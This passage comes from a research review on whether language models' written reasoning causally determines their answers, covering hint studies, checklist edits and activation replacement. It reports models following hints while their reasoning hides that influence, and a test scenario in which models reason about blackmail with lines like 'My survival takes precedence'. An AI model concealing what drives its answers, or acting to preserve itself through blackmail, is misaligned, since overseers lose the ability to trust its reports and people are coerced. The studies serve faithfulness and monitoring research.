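where the sum runs over all possible texts c. Nobody can list them all, but a random sample is enough. Suppose half of the texts written for q argue for B and lead to a probability of 0.9, while the other half argue for A and lead to 0.1. The average is 0.5, but a single text would give 0.9 or 0.1. With 100 texts, the standard error is 0.4/√100 = 0.04. There is no need to match individual texts across prompts, because the answer depends on the words in front of the model and not on the random numbers that produced them.

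Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single reasoning text is inadequate for causal claims about reasoning models. They regenerate the reasoning from chosen points, often 100 times per sentence, and compare the resulting distributions of answers.

### Hinted questions

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, crossed prompts and reasoning in this way. They tested three small models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 4B), then Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, and OpenbookQA, which covers elementary science. The small models also answered science questions from ARC-Easy.

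The hint always pointed to an answer that the model had not chosen by default, and it took one of three forms:

- **Professor:** a sentence reports that a Stanford professor favors the answer.
- **Metadata:** a block of XML code attached to the question contains the answer.
- **Black squares:** a black square marks the correct option in several worked examples and the hinted option in the question itself.

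The mediation analysis used reasoning that didn't mention the hint. The study's "natural indirect effect" keeps the hint-free prompt but swaps in the reasoning produced with the hint, so it is the pure indirect effect (0.35 in the example above). Neither of the study's two effects includes the mediated interaction.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect on the probability of the hinted answer differed clearly from zero for every small model on every dataset. It was larger than the direct effect for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA and OpenbookQA, and smaller for Gemma on OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy. With metadata, the direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect, and the reverse was usually true with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that the model can use metadata without reasoning because it gives the answer away, whereas the squares are subtle enough to work through the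 reasoning. The hints also differed greatly in strength. On ARC-Easy, metadata switched Gemma to the hinted answer on 2,282 of 2,376 questions, while black squares did so on only 69.

Qwen-3-32B had a negative indirect effect with metadata on both datasets. Its hinted reasoning, placed after the hint-free question, made the hinted answer less likely than its ordinary reasoning did. The text may therefore have lowered the probability of the hinted answer while the direct path raised it, in which case a share mediated would be meaningless. The probability can't have dropped very much, since an answer that wasn't the model's default choice starts at 50% at most.

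Here too, the comparison between the two paths depended on the output measure. The indirect effect exceeded the direct one more often when the researchers measured the fall in the other options than when they measured the rise in the hinted one. They conclude that reasoning can work by ruling out alternatives. But if the answer options had all the probability, the fall would equal the rise, so the difference must come from words that aren't answer options.

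The model always chose the most probable next word, so each prompt had only one text. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise, but this text may not be typical of what users get from sampling. The example texts in the study also end by stating an answer. If those endings stayed in the mediator, some of the indirect effect could come from the model copying that answer.

### Editing a checklist

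With free text, it is hard to say what answer an edited version should lead to. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, avoided this by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written structure into an answer. In chemistry grading, for example, the rule adds up the points for the checklist items marked "true", so flipping an item implies a known new grade. They tested twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. The percentages below are averages over the models:

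| Task | Written structure | Edit | Answer fits the model's own structure | Answer fits the edited structure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | true-or-false checklist | flip items | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | answers to sub-questions | flip answers | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims against tables (TabFact) | database query | change columns or operators | 29% | 48% | 22% |
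| Predicting code output (CRUXEval) | variable values at each step | change a value | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between the first percentage and the last, and conclude that written structures influence the answer but don't reliably determine it. The gap alone is weak evidence of a bypass, because the last percentage can never exceed the first and random slips in applying the rule would also produce a gap. Models often failed to follow even their own structures, which suggests that many of them have trouble applying the rule.

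The code task gives better evidence. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, gave an answer that fit the list of values it had written in 74% of cases, but followed an edited version of the list in only 17%. It can evidently apply the rule, so it was probably computing the output from the program, which was still in the prompt. That is a sensible bypass, because the edited list contradicts the program and looks like a mistake.

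Somov and colleagues then let eight of the models pass the structure to a software tool that applied the rule. The gap fell below 3 percentage points in most settings. They take this as evidence that much of the original problem was difficulty applying the rule. However, the tool also closes the side path, since the answer now depends only on what the model passes to it, so the gap would also shrink if the models had been using that path.

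Telling the models to trust the edited structure had mixed results. With the strongest wording, the share of cases in which Qwen3-8B followed both structures rose from 52% to 63% in grading but fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking. After training to prefer answers that follow the edit, the share was 73% in grading and 29% in fact-checking.

Most models also followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that corrected one. The two kinds of edits apply to different questions, because researchers can correct a structure only if the model got it wrong. The questions where the model got the structure wrong are probably harder, which could explain part of the difference.

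Edits can also underestimate a text's influence if the model would never have written the new words itself. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that were about to blackmail someone in a test scenario. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the surrounding text in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point.

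### Replacing a stated step inside the model

Researchers can also leave the words alone and replace the activations behind them. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested both methods on the same questions. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of facts about invented names, such as "The r of X is Y", and questions that required following two to six facts in a row. The models had to state each intermediate name. For each step, the researchers replaced the activations at the stated name with those from a run in which the model stated a different name, then checked whether the model gave the answer that the new name implied.

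| Change in Qwen3-4B | Runs that switched to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2% |
| Replace the fact's activations in the prompt | 83% |
| Replace the stated name's activations at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Insert the same activations at a random position | 11.3% |

In this task, the answer depends mostly on the stated steps. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the rate for stated names was 54.8% overall, falling from 68% with two facts to 30% with six.

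Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its stated steps, by 11.4 points on matched cases. Whether it does depends on what counts as the mediator. A text edit changes the input to every layer at the name's position, whereas a replacement at layer 8 leaves the original name in the earlier layers, where it can still affect later words. If the mediator is the text itself, the edit is the more complete test, and the lower figure from replacement is partly due to routes that the replacement missed.

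Qwen3-4B looks completely different in Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*. They replaced the activations at the reasoning text, one layer at a time, with activations from a run without reasoning. They then compared the drop in the answer's log-probability with the drop from replacing equally many other positions:

index = (reasoning drop − other drop) / (reasoning drop + other drop)

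The index is set to zero if it would be negative or if both drops are tiny. "Bypass" is 1 minus the index, so Qwen3-4B's average index of 0.0000 on StrategyQA would mean a bypass of 100%.

Both the tasks and the meaning of "bypass" differ. If replacing the reasoning and replacing other positions each lower the log-probability by 1, the index is zero, even though the reasoning has a large effect. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that earlier layers may already have copied information from the reasoning to other positions. A low index at one layer therefore doesn't show that the answer bypassed the text.

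### Features shared by the reasoning and the direct answer

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model uses the same concepts with and without written reasoning. They used sparse-autoencoder features as the concepts and recorded which ones were active at the answer position under both conditions, across five models and four datasets. Between 33% and 75% of the features behind the direct answer were also active after reasoning.

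They then deleted the shared features from the direct-answer run and measured how much the answer's probability fell. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the fall was 96% as large for Qwen3-8B, and 90% as large for Qwen3-1.7B, as when they deleted all the active features. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect. But the amount of overlap hardly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8% more likely than average to have an above-median effect.

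These results show that the shared features affect the answer, but not that the answer depends on the written reasoning. The direct-answer run contains no written reasoning, and even when the model reasons first, the question itself could activate the same features. Researchers would still have to change the written reasoning to measure its effect on the answer.

### When the text is a cause but not the full reason

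In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the question is whether you can transport a coin along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's "high viscosity" would hold the coin back and answered no. With the professor hint, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity, so the flow would carry the coin along, and answered yes without ever mentioning the professor.

If pasting that text after the hint-free question also produces a yes, the text causes the answer. But it leaves out why the model changed its account of mercury, so a reader could follow the reasoning to the answer without learning how the prompt shaped that reasoning. The bypass could therefore be zero even when the most important influence is hidden, much as a strict bottleneck can leak information through its concept values.

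Macar and colleagues studied how such an influence builds up. They chose 40 questions on which a professor hint made a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each, they took a text that reached this answer without mentioning the hint, pasted its first sentences after the hint-free question, and let the model continue 100 times. The rate of hinted answers rose as they pasted more sentences, usually gradually. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* (2025), an earlier post on the work, gives an example in which eight sentences raise the rate from 10% to 30%.

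These increases don't estimate the hint's average indirect effect, because the researchers selected texts that ended in the hinted answer. The model sometimes writes a text that ends in the same wrong answer without a hint, and pasting in that text would probably raise the rate too. An unbiased estimate would average over all the texts written with the hint, including those that end in a different answer.

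Reading more carefully may not reveal the influence. In informal tests described in the post, smaller models found no flaw in the hinted reasoning, and stronger models often agreed with it even though they could answer the questions correctly on their own.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a text that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They found that sampling more texts often produced one that mentioned it. With the professor hint, Gemma had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 texts. With metadata or black squares, extra samples made little difference for the small models. Sampling more texts also doesn't help an auditor who has only the text behind a particular decision, though it helps one who can generate many.

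A text can also include a reason that has little influence on the model's actions. In the blackmail scenario, models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When Macar and colleagues kept resampling until such statements no longer appeared anywhere in the reasoning, the distribution of final actions hardly changed. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. So a large indirect effect for a whole text doesn't mean that every reason in it contributed.

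Outside researchers can't run the crossed-prompt test on many of the newest models. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026) tested thirty models and found that all of them still follow incorrect hints to some extent. The GPT-5.6 models followed the hints relatively often, but their output rarely mentioned doing so. However, the GPT and Gemini models and the newest Claude models show users only a summary of their reasoning. Pasting a summary after another prompt would measure the effect of the summary, not of the text the model used.
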